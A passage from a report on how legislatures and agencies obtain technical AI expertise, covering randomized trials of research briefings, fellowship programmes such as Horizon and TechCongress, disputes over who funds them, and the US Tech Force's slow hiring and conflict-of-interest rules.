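Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested a similar approach for AI by working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails contained expert information about AI policy, others told a story, and a control version described only the think tank. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. Engagement meant clicking on links or signing up for and attending a webinar, so the study doesn't show whether offices will act on the material. Offices in states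 with less experience of AI policy engaged more, which suggests that a broker could find willing offices in places without AI specialists.

### A policy adopted in Brazil

The clearest evidence that a short briefing can change policy comes from local government in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with the national association of municipalities at its convention for newly elected mayors. They invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the experiment, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters for taxpayers. A local instructor explained what the letters contained and how much they had raised tax payments in earlier studies. Mayors who attended also received a short written summary.

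Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors came. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they used reminder letters. The mayors who came were probably keener than the rest, so Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors, whether or not they came, with all those who were not invited. They then scaled up the difference to allow for the low attendance.

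Attending the session made municipalities 10.3 percentage points more likely to use the letters, from a base of 31.7 percent in the control group. The standard error was 5.3 points, giving a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Interviews with mayors and with finance staff, who had less reason to flatter the organisers, gave almost the same estimate. Finance staff in the invited municipalities also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, so mayors had apparently passed the information on to the people who would send them.

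This reached the fourth step of the ladder, adoption, although the team could not observe whether more people then paid their taxes. The policy was also easy to adopt, since reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and about a third of municipalities already used them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may simply have learned that the letters existed, and that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked just as well. The convention's trusted local host may also have helped.

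A Brazilian mayor can also order a change directly, whereas a congressional aide has to persuade a legislator, who then has to persuade hundreds of others. The mayor's nearest equivalent in AI is probably an official at a testing body such as AISI or CAISI who can change a testing procedure without new legislation. An improvement to a test that an institute already runs could spread much as the letters did, but a requirement that would delay a company's next model might not, because the company would have a reason to fight it.

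In a second experiment, with 764 municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues found that officials gave up part of an experimental budget, worth about $36 on average, to learn the results of a study on early childhood programmes. Most then moved their estimates towards its findings, but about a quarter did not change theirs. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, though less than statistical theory would justify. They can evidently tell stronger evidence from weaker to some extent if they are told the size of the study, which an engineer describing an unpublished test from memory may leave out.

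### Experts with something to gain

The researchers in these trials had little to gain financially from a legislator's decision. Lab staff often have more at stake, so an aide has good reason to treat the same advice differently when it comes from them. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested how much the source of a briefing matters. In a southern US state, they gave the same information about bills on veterans' affairs to a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans and was well known in the legislature, and to a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff. Each briefed a randomly chosen group of legislators in person.

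The staff member's briefings raised legislators' public support for the bills by about 4 percentage points. The campaigner's briefings had no detectable effect, even though he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. Three other experiments, in a northern state, also found no effect when lobbyists for colleges emailed information to legislators. Those were weaker tests because they measured only whether legislators tweeted their support, and in one of them no legislator in either group did.

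The veterans' experiment compared only two people, and one may have been better at explaining bills. Still, the result is discouraging for labs. If legislators discounted a disabled veteran who spoke up for other veterans, they may also discount an engineer whose shares could lose value under a bill. The result is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about regulatory capture, since it suggests that legislators take a speaker's interests into account.

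One lawmaker interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* wanted more contact with academics so that bill ideas would be "driven by evidence instead of lobbyists". All the interviewees thought independent research agencies would help most, and they also supported joint workshops and policy fellowships with universities. Lab staff could contribute to such schemes, but they could not replace academics as an alternative to lobbyists.

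The factsheets in SCOPE summarised a body of research, much of it public, whereas an AI engineer's most useful knowledge may be a single unpublished result from inside one company. A broker can arrange for an aide to hear about that result, within the limits of the engineer's contract, but cannot easily find a second expert to confirm it.

### What a broker for AI could copy

Starting with the office's own needs is the easiest part of the design to copy, and it would be especially valuable in AI because a lab that offers briefings chooses the subject. If an aide instead begins by asking the broker a question, such as how to define a serious AI incident, the lab has less room to steer the conversation towards a topic that suits it.

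The roster would need independent experts as well as lab staff. The Penn State team gave its researchers an online forum where they could see each other's draft answers, which reduced duplication and let them fill gaps. In AI, a similar forum could let an academic or a former government tester challenge an engineer's claim before it reached the aide. Since aides disliked crowded meetings, the broker might bring one lab engineer and one independent expert and collect other comments in writing.

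Recruiting the engineers would take a different approach. Scott, Crowley and colleagues found that awarding digital badges to researchers who contributed did not increase contributions. The academics preferred an award they could list on a CV, which could help them get promoted or persuade their university to pay for travel. An engineer at an AI lab is more likely to need the company's permission. A broker could ask labs to approve a list of staff in advance, but then each lab would decide which of its employees officials met. Former employees would avoid that problem if their exit agreements allowed them to speak, though they might still own shares in the lab.

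A ban on lobbying would help but would not be enough, because an engineer can describe every weakness of a proposed safety test without ever opposing the bill that contains it. The broker could also require lab staff to tell the office who employs them and whether they own shares, and could attach this disclosure to anything they write. The child policy programme had less need for such a rule.

An AI broker could also copy the trial. If more offices wanted help than it could serve, it could choose among them at random and later compare the bills from both groups. At the pilot's cost of $1,600 per office, helping 50 offices would cost about $80,000, although specialist staff might make an AI version more expensive. Finding enough bills would be harder. Even in child and family policy, which has a steady flow of legislation, 96 offices produced only 108 bills with research language in six months,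 so a narrower subject might need a longer trial or several state legislatures. The programme's developers at Penn State are themselves turning to state policymaking. The William T. Grant Foundation's *States as Laboratories* describes a planned trial of the programme in state policymaking on substance use, and a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah gives the sample as 30 states.

A panel of engineers from outside the labs could check draft AI bills for technical errors without knowing which offices had received help. This would be a better measure than counting research terms, because a clause can cite three studies and still regulate the wrong part of a system.

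## Fellowships that pay technical people to work in policy

A fellowship puts a technical specialist in a policy office full time, often for a year. In the United States, the Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI, biotechnology and similar fields in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. TechCongress, another nonprofit, places technologists only in Congress. Neither requires government experience, so an AI lab engineer could apply to both.

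### Selection, training and matching

Horizon chooses fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. It planned to make most offers for its 2027 fellowship by the end of November 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). From January to March, the new fellows train remotely and part-time, so they can keep their old jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.

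Matching takes up April and May. Fellows decide which organisations to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview preparation. Horizon says that most fellows receive several offers and nearly all find a place. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, recalled someone comparing the process to a dating app. Because both sides choose, Horizon cannot assign a fellow to a powerful senator, but an office has an obvious reason to accept a specialist whose salary it does not have to pay.

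Horizon fellows with a PhD or at least three years' relevant experience earn $130,000 for a year and may be able to stay for a second term. Horizon has added a senior level for 2027, which pays $190,000 or more and typically requires at least 12 years' experience. Junior fellows serve six months on a base salary of $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. All fellows also receive $17,000 towards benefits.

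In 2023, when the standard salary was $105,000, Zwetsloot argued against paying much more because a high salary might attract people who would not later work for ordinary government pay, and Horizon wants its fellows to stay in public service. Horizon has since loosened that principle for urgent work. In July 2026 it took applications for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to the executive branch to work on AI security as soon as possible. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists pay of $170,000 to more than $200,000, with senior fellows starting at $250,000. The research scientist vacancy at NIST, which houses CAISI, offered at most $197,200, so a senior rapid-response fellow who stayed in government in a similar post would have to take a pay cut.

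TechCongress pays less, with its 2027 fellows due to receive $6,500 a month from January to October, or $65,000 in all, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. It looks mainly for people with two to six years' experience. It has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. It placed 14 in 2025 and 15 in 2026, though it had hoped to recruit 20 for 2026 (TechCongress, 2025).

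### Work in the host office

A TechCongress fellow reports to a senior member of the host office's staff, such as its legislative director, and does much the same work as other congressional aides, including researching policy, preparing hearings and writing legislation. Horizon also leaves the host entirely in charge of its fellows' work. Both organisations therefore pay fellows who take instructions from their hosts, although TechCongress asks its fellows to write and speak about their experience from time to time.

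Of the 15 fellows who started in 2026, ten joined legislators' offices and five joined committees, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Nine of the descriptions of their work mention AI. Jeremy Yu works on AI and energy for Representative Julie Fedorchak, including permits, power transmission and data centres. Kent Keil covers AI, quantum technology and workforce policy for Senator Mike Rounds, one of the hosts of the AI Insight Forums. La Chiara Landrum is helping the House Appropriations Committee track its public proceedings, which has little to do with regulating AI.

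A fellow can therefore get much closer to policy text than a conference guest can, though working in the right office does not guarantee it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Matthew McMillan was a TechCongress fellow in Trahan's office that year, but TechCongress lists his subject as consumer protection, with a focus on privacy. We would need to know who worked on the framework before counting his placement as evidence that the programme influenced it.

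### Research fellowships at institutes

Some fellowships in AI policy do not place anyone in government. GovAI, a think tank, runs a three-month research fellowship in Washington that pays $21,000. According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before choosing a project with a supervisor from GovAI's staff or network. They might produce a report, a journal article or an opinion piece. GovAI also arranges workshops and sessions with policy experts, and encourages fellows to discuss their next job with its contacts. It had 13 fellows in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026 (GovAI, 2026).

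A GovAI fellow sees no confidential drafts, and no official is waiting for an answer, so the research may go unread. But the fellow can study a problem that no office has asked about and publish a conclusion that a legislator would not welcome. Horizon also places some fellows in think tanks, where they do similar work for longer, so the total number of Horizon fellows overstates how many have worked in government.

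GovAI also runs a part-time programme for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Three groups had finished it by November 2026, and a fourth was due to finish in December. The Foundation for American Innovation, which helps run the technical conference in Washington, has a similar fellowship for mid-career conservative staff. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Courses like these may do more for an office in the long run than a visiting fellow, because existing aides will probably stay after the course, whereas a fellow may leave with the expertise after ten months.

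### How many fellows come from AI labs

TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* gives short biographies of 16 people, one more than its list of placements includes. None of the biographies mentions working for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

A broader count includes anyone who has worked for a company that develops advanced AI models, whatever their job there, or for one of its subsidiaries. That gives four people:

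- Rae Moar built software-testing infrastructure at Google.
- Elizabeth Merrigan led work on teenagers' safety on Facebook at Meta.
- Daniel Reichert designed cryptographic security at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.
- Yalini Prabhakaran led responsible AI at GitHub, also owned by Microsoft, and had earlier worked on privacy at Meta.

Prabhakaran is the only one of the four whose most recent job was mainly about AI, and none of them describes building or testing an advanced model. Their biographies are about 50 words long and could leave out an employer, but few applicants for a technology fellowship would omit a job at OpenAI.

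The rest of the group includes consultants, data scientists and several military veterans. Katherine Jin co-founded a company that makes infection-control products and had already worked on AI bills for a New York state senator. On this evidence, TechCongress mainly trains technically skilled people who are new to Congress, and seldom connects Congress with the labs. These fellows still help with the shortage of expertise, since they can answer questions about permits for data centres or the security of government computers without having trained a language model. However, fellows from outside the labs cannot tell an office what a lab's unpublished tests have found.

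The four with experience at large technology companies can offer something closer to that. Merrigan now works on online safety for Senator Brian Schatz and should know which measures a platform could easily adopt and which would be expensive. A former employee may also be too quick to accept the company's view of what is practical, or too eager to act on old grievances. Prabhakaran's work at the House Judiciary Committee includes antitrust, in which two of her former employers, Microsoft and Meta, have a large interest.

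This is one group from an early-career programme, and Horizon has recruited from labs at least occasionally. In 2023, a fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked about fellows who came directly from big AI companies, Zwetsloot did not dispute that there were some. He replied that working at such a company does not make someone its supporter, and that some former employees are quite critical because of what they saw there.

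Pay probably explains part of the shortage of lab staff. Anthropic advertised a research engineering job in London with a salary starting at £260,000 a year, several times what TechCongress pays for ten months. An engineer would also have to give up their job unless the lab agreed to hold it open. The US Tech Force, a federal programme, lets company engineers work in government with the option of returning to their companies.

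### Meta's money in the British government

An AI company can also pay for a fellowship without sending its own staff. In January 2026, the UK government announced a group of AI fellows who would work in government for a year. Meta gave $1 million for the scheme, which runs through the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

*Government deepens private sector tech push with AI partnerships* (Horton, 2026) describes two of the planned projects. For transport, fellows will develop models that analyse images and video to help councils decide which repairs to do first. For defence and national security, they will build AI systems that work offline or inside secure networks, so officials can use them without exposing classified data.

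The government will own everything the fellows develop, according to CMS's *UK deploys AI experts to upgrade public services and boost national security* (2026). The tools will also be open source, so departments can run, inspect and change them without depending on a supplier. These terms stop Meta from turning the projects into products that only Meta can sell. The company may still gain goodwill among officials who could later buy its products or help regulate them.

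Horton names four of the fellows. Three came from universities (Surrey, York and King's College London) and one from the Turing Institute itself, so the scheme connects academics, more than Meta's engineers, with government. The fellows were to build software rather than draft AI rules, which leaves fewer opportunities to tilt a rule in Meta's favour. Their year was due to end in early 2027. The most convincing result would be for a council to plan its repairs with the road tool and keep using it after the fellows had left.

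### The dispute over who pays

The American schemes put fellows much closer to AI legislation, and their funding has been more controversial. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set up the Horizon fellowship as a trial and given almost $3 million for its first group in 2022.

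According to Lazzaro's summary of Politico's findings, the three senators who hosted the AI Insight Forums with Chuck Schumer each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a closely related issue. So did Blumenthal, who had recently announced a plan to license AI developers. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security.

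Many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to leading labs and had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Critics also feared that its network was steering Washington towards AI's long-term risks and away from more immediate rules that would restrict companies.

These two complaints partly conflict, because a licensing system designed for long-term risks would restrict the labs too, though it might also protect established companies from new competitors. Lazzaro says the fellows directly influence AI policy but gives no example of a clause they changed. The reporting shows who had access and who paid for it, which was reason enough for concern, but not what the fellows did with that access.

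Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions and lets fellows and their hosts set the agenda. Its fundraising policy bars money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Even if Horizon follows this policy, which would prevent donors from telling fellows what to write, donors can still affect policy by choosing which kinds of specialists to fund. An office with a free expert on AI security and none on employment law will probably focus more on security, even if nobody asks it to.

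Horizon has since attracted more funders. Tax filings record $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The largest was Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, which provided $11.8 million, or 39 percent. The next largest were the National Philanthropic Trust, with $7.5 million, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $6.5 million. Both manage charitable accounts for other donors, so tax filings may not name the person who chose to give. Almost half the recorded money came through these two organisations, and a host office would have to ask Horizon to find out whether any of it came from people with shares in AI labs.

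Horizon also funds other fellowship organisations. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). A legislator who takes fellows from different programmes to avoid depending on one funder may still receive some support from the same source.

A second dispute concerned technology companies' support for AAAS, a scientific society. In 2023, AAAS placed six AI fellows in the Senate for a year, with five senators and the Banking Committee. The fellows had previously worked in universities, federal agencies and technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google, according to Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). That December, Politico reported that technology companies were supporting AAAS while its fellows helped Congress consider AI rules.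 The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* describes Microsoft and Google as paying fellows' salaries indirectly.

The conflict of interest was more direct here than at Horizon, because Congress was considering rules for the companies that provided the money. A society like AAAS can make it harder for a company to place an ally in a particular office by keeping donors out of the choice of fellows and hosts, but the company still has a stake in the rules. Two of the five senators, Rounds and Martin Heinrich, had also appeared in Politico's October report, so two of the Senate's leaders on AI were relying on expertise partly funded by outsiders with an interest in AI policy.

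Lazzaro says such arrangements are legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows nonprofits to cover fellows' salaries. Some legislators have since considered closer checks. An AI bill published by the Senate Commerce Committee includes a section titled "Certifications and audits of temporary fellows", next to one that would expand the government's authority to hire critical technical experts. Outside organisations were still paying for fellows in Congress in 2026.

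By then, part of the debate had moved from who should fund fellows to why Congress needed them. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that privately funded technology fellowships were broadly positive, especially if they persuaded skilled people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress relied on the private sector for expertise when it could hire experts itself. Zwetsloot had made a similar point in 2023, saying that fellowships were not a long-term solution and that government needed the capacity permanently.

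Congress had more of that capacity until it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years under a politically balanced board of legislators. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a modern equivalent would cost close to $100 million a year. GAO has partly filled the gap with a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100, which Kosar calls "better than nothing".

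Ending private fellowships before Congress hires replacements would leave many offices more dependent on companies. Aides who lost a fellow would still be offered plenty of briefings, but mostly by people whose employers want something from Congress. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta spent $26 million. The four companies' combined spending that year was over 60 percent more than Horizon's recorded grants over three years, although much of Google's and Meta's lobbying concerned subjects other than AI.

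### Where fellows go next

Horizon says that over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles after their fellowship. Some went to the State Department, the Department of War or the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) highlights 2025 fellows who went on to work for Congress. GovAI's alumni have gone to governments, think tanks, universities and frontier AI companies, so a fellowship can also supply labs with people who know how Washington works.

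Horizon's 90 percent figure is hard to interpret. "Policy" includes jobs at think tanks as well as federal agencies, and could include jobs on a lab's own policy team. The figure also does not show how long people stayed or what they would have done without the fellowship. Horizon selects people who want a career in public service, and many of them might have found a government job anyway.

A fairer test would compare fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place. If 90 percent of fellows and 60 percent of those finalists were working in policy two years later, the fellowship would have raised the share by about 30 percentage points. Horizon already interviews its applicants, so the main extra work would be contacting the rejected ones again.

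Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors on where to give, interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows and other people in US policy for its assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Every fellow interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. At the time, Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows, and everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service.

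Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors but judged that it was too early to evaluate the effect on fellows' careers with confidence. The fellows it interviewed had all received a salary and a career opportunity from Horizon, which gave them some reason to describe it favorably. The assessment covered placements and careers, but not whether any law or agency decision had changed.

The programmes offer some examples of fellows' work, but it is difficult to draw conclusions about AI policy from them. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked for highlights of Horizon's first year, Zwetsloot chose a fellow who had helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks. TechCongress credits its 2025 fellows with supporting legislation on subjects including generative AI and age verification. "Supporting" could mean drafting a bill's central clause or organising the hearing at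 which someone else defended it. Host offices could show what a fellow contributed by keeping dated drafts and recording which changes the fellow proposed.

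## Company engineers on leave in government: the US Tech Force

The US Tech Force lets some company staff take unpaid leave to work in government, so they don't have to give up their jobs as most fellows do. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, launched the programme in December 2025. Staff on leave are only a small part of the scheme. Most places go to early-career software engineers and data specialists, who apply independently.

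### How the programme works

OPM wanted a first cohort of 1,000 people, who would each spend two years in a federal agency. It advertises the posts, tests the applicants and gives agencies lists of those who pass. The agencies choose whom to hire, pay the salaries and decide what the recruits work on. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) put the expected pay at about $130,000 to $195,000.

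Tech Force pay is far below what AI labs offer but generous for a junior civil servant. The US Digital Corps, the government's older scheme for early-career technologists, starts its Washington fellows at $86,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). A person familiar with the Tech Force told Nextgov/FCW that its candidates lacked the experience usual at their grade, and that it was unclear how their pay would affect colleagues' morale.

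Recruits join the "excepted service", a class of federal jobs exempt from some hiring rules. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) sets out that department's terms. An appointment lasts up to two years, the department can extend it to four, and it gives no right to a government job afterwards. Applicants must take a standard technical test and go through a résumé review and interviews.

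OPM's first list of partner companies included OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google Public Sector. OPM later added nine more, including Scale AI and Cognition AI. Anthropic is on neither list. MeriTalk put the total at 37 in June 2026. According to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, partners can provide training and mentors, nominate their own employees for government posts, and promise to consider former recruits for jobs.

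### Company managers and public applicants

The Commerce rules describe two ways to enter the Tech Force. Anyone can register on the Public Track. On the Industry Track, a partner company nominates someone, who receives a private link to a job announcement that does not appear in public searches. The department must then check the nominee's planned duties for conflicts of interest.

OPM mainly wants the companies to supply experienced engineering managers, who will lead teams of younger recruits. The managers draw a government salary while on leave, and the Justice Department has agreed that they may keep their unvested company shares.

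Only these nominees connect current company staff with government. A recent graduate on the Public Track may meet people from OpenAI through the training and hope to work there later, but is unlikely to know how a lab tests its models.

Few managers seem to have arrived. In March 2026, OPM was recruiting more than 100 managers from over 20 companies, including OpenAI and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Two months later, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said three or four were in the process of starting. Kevin Hennecken, who runs the Tech Force, said 15 or more were in the pipeline and OPM still had to match them with agencies, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). Hennecken expected the first manager to start the following week, at OPM itself, but could not say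 which company the person came from. That manager had started by the time of a conference in June.

Neither a later count nor the name of any company that has supplied a manager appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the Tech Force has brought anyone from an AI lab into government. Even if all 15 had started by November, they would have made up only about 3 percent of the roughly 500 recruits then at work.

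LawAI had warned that managers might be hard to recruit. They have the most deferred pay at stake, and ethics officials may have to review each person's finances and duties individually, and again when a project changes. The Justice Department's decision on shares resolved part of the problem, but it came only in March, when OPM had hoped to complete the cohort.

### Why hiring was slow

OPM missed that deadline. In mid-April it was still sending agencies the names of more than 700 candidates. By late May the programme had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started work. About 60 had started by the June conference, although Hennecken had predicted more than 100 for that month. On 17 November, Kupor said that about 500 engineers were working in agencies (Alder, 2026, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*). That was about eight times the June figure, but still half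 the original goal more than seven months after the deadline.

Candidates had to wait for an agency to choose them and then wait again to start. LawAI had expected problems at both stages. Excepted-service hiring can skip steps that make ordinary federal hiring take about 100 days, but it does not shorten security clearances, which take two to six months or more for the average new employee. LawAI suggested interim clearances so that people could start work during the full check. Agencies also had to pay for recruits from their existing budgets because Congress had not funded the programme.

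Officials' accounts largely support this. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that agencies' personnel offices were confused about which rules applied. For example, federal employees who have lost their jobs normally get priority for other posts they are qualified for, but not for Tech Force posts. The offices were also unused to hiring from a central list.

In June, a memo to agency heads, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026), reported 911 vetted candidates in the Tech Force pools: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. It urged agencies to move quickly to keep candidates interested, and asked them to resolve delays in interview panels, funding, security checks and onboarding.

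Eric Sidle, the chief information officer at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, said agencies' personnel offices had other priorities too, and he did not blame OPM. Sidle would have liked to hire 50 to 100 of the candidates, but the department had to overhaul its own hiring process and had only reached background checks by late May. Dawn Zimmer, who holds the same post at the Department of Energy, complained that even if the Tech Force supplied 300 people, the personnel office might need a month to get them started.

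Veterans' preference, which gives former members of the armed forces an advantage in federal hiring, caused a more public dispute. OPM applies it to the Tech Force. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, spent time on administrative leave for writing on LinkedIn that the preference had made hiring difficult. A workforce expert interviewed for *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (Newhouse, 2026) said that many federal hiring rules, including this one, had not been updated in decades and had become "procedural hurdles".

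None of these accounts comes from the personnel offices they mostly blame. But much of the delay does seem to have arisen inside agencies, because OPM had hundreds of vetted candidates available while only a few dozen were at work. A long wait would be a particular problem for a manager from an AI lab, whose knowledge of the newest models could be out of date within months.

### Earlier programmes

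Few comparable schemes have hired 500 technologists in a year. The AI Talent Surge, which followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, hired about 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, according to LawAI. It included a large joint recruitment of data scientists (OPM, 2024). The Presidential Innovation Fellows program, which recruits from technology companies, startups and other organisations, has only 17 fellows in 2026, according to MeriTalk.

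The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *AI Talent Surge Progress Report* (2024) suggested another way to bring in company experience. It proposed investing in "trust and safety" specialists, who try to prevent harmful uses of technology, at a time when companies were cutting such staff. Specialists who have lost a company job have no post to return to, which removes one conflict of interest. But government can recruit this way only when companies are making cuts, and the people they let go may not know the newest models.

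LawAI thinks the Tech Force most resembles the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which recruited early-career staff in many fields and ended in 2025. As with the Tech Force, OPM vetted applicants centrally and agencies decided whom to hire. Over the programme's last ten years, on average, half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which seems to have discouraged hiring, and some finalists may have taken other jobs during the long wait.

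The Tech Force could repeat that failure on a larger scale. We cannot calculate its placement rate by comparing the 911 candidates in June with the 500 recruits in November, because OPM hires on a rolling basis and the pool keeps changing. OPM could settle the question by publishing how many candidates in each vetted group eventually found a post.

The US Digital Corps avoided some of these problems. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, employed the fellows directly and lent them out after asking both fellows and agencies what they wanted. But the Corps' 2024 cohort had only about 70 fellows. For a scheme as large as the Tech Force, LawAI suggests a matching system like the one that assigns new American doctors to hospitals. *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, from the Federation of American Scientists, also describes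 recruiting centrally for many agencies as very promising.

The government has lost far more technologists than the Tech Force has supplied. FedScoop reported in May 2026 that more than 16,500 people in IT roles had left since President Trump took office, so 500 recruits would replace about 3 percent of them. The administration had also closed 18F, an in-house technology consultancy, and turned the US Digital Service, which brought in specialists for fixed terms, into the US DOGE Service.

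Max Stier, who leads the Partnership for Public Service, said in Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* that the new programme overlapped a great deal with the old Digital Service. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat from Virginia, called the new programme a "band-aid". The comparison with the Digital Service matters for the government's dependence on companies as well as for staff numbers, because an agency that has lost its own engineering managers has more need to borrow them.

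### Whether recruits work on AI policy

Most of the advertised work has little to do with rules for AI. OPM's *Making Government Cool Again* gives examples such as using AI on defence problems, replacing old software at the tax and social security agencies, and writing software to reform Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. Kupor plans to have recruits at OPM look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. The case studies officials presented at a White House meeting concerned digital services, old computer systems and staffing, according to OPM.

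The programme has similar offshoots. OPM and NASA launched NASA Force in March 2026 to recruit for the space agency. War Force followed in mid-2026 and seeks hundreds of engineers with AI, automation and data skills for the Department of War (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). The department presents it as part of a strategy to automate and improve government technology (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*). Kupor wants more recruitment tracks for individual departments, Robles reported in November (2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*).

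Building software can still affect governance, since an engineer may help decide how the military tests a model before using it. Tech Force teams also report to the head of their agency or someone the head appoints, so a recruit who finds a serious fault in an AI system may reach a decision-maker faster than most employees could. An engineer who advises an agency on which model to buy can affect a lab's income, but not the rules the lab must follow.

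The clearest link to AI policy would be a post testing models at CAISI. LawAI points out that the Tech Force's list of projects doesn't include such testing and argues for adding it, partly because it would attract good applicants who can't easily get that experience outside government. The Commerce rules come closer to including AI policy work, since they allow AI recruits to develop "governance frameworks" and CAISI is part of that department, but the phrase could simply mean rules for the department's own use of AI. None of the projects that OPM has publicised involves CAISI.

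A manager from an AI lab would also be hard to place there. The Commerce rules bar fellows from matters that directly and predictably affect their company's finances. Someone on leave from OpenAI could hardly test OpenAI's models, and might have to avoid its rivals' models too, because a bad result for a rival could help OpenAI. The manager might still be able to teach CAISI's staff to build better tests, if the ethics officials agreed. But the rules would often prevent the manager from helping officials who want to know about the manager's own lab.

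### Sending federal staff into companies

In June 2026, Hennecken said OPM also wanted more ways for federal employees to work temporarily in the private sector and then return to government, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. Hennecken named NASA as a possible place for such exchanges and said the companies OPM had consulted about NASA Force were "super gung-ho" about a two-way arrangement. NASA employees could already spend time at companies such as Boeing and Blue Origin, but only for a week or two, as far as Hennecken knew.

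Few agencies have the legal power to exchange staff with companies on a larger scale. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) found that Congress had created only a few authorities for such exchanges, which gave agencies little practical chance to try them. The Defense Department has an exchange for cyber and IT staff, and bills in both houses of Congress would create one for NASA.

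LawAI had recommended that the Tech Force include one- to two-year placements in companies for permanent government employees. After returning, they could share what they had learned with colleagues, whereas the Tech Force's teams might keep to themselves. The placements would also give the government's own technical managers more experience, so agencies might need to borrow fewer managers from industry.

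Sending officials to work at AI companies could be more useful for AI policy than bringing company managers into government. A CAISI tester who spent a year at a lab would see how the company checks its models and then take that knowledge back to a permanent government job. The tester might also return with friends at the lab and the lab's view of which rules are practical, which is how cultural capture begins. A confidentiality agreement could limit what the tester used afterwards. The plans so far centre on NASA, so they would not show whether any of this happens.

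### Keeping the recruits

Tech Force recruits may take what they learn out of government after two years. They can apply to stay, but the programme does not necessarily expect them to, and it promotes government experience partly as a route to a better job in industry. A House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent posts (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). The bill's sponsor wants to "open the door" to longer service. It will lapse when a new Congress begins in early January 2027, unless the current one passes it first.

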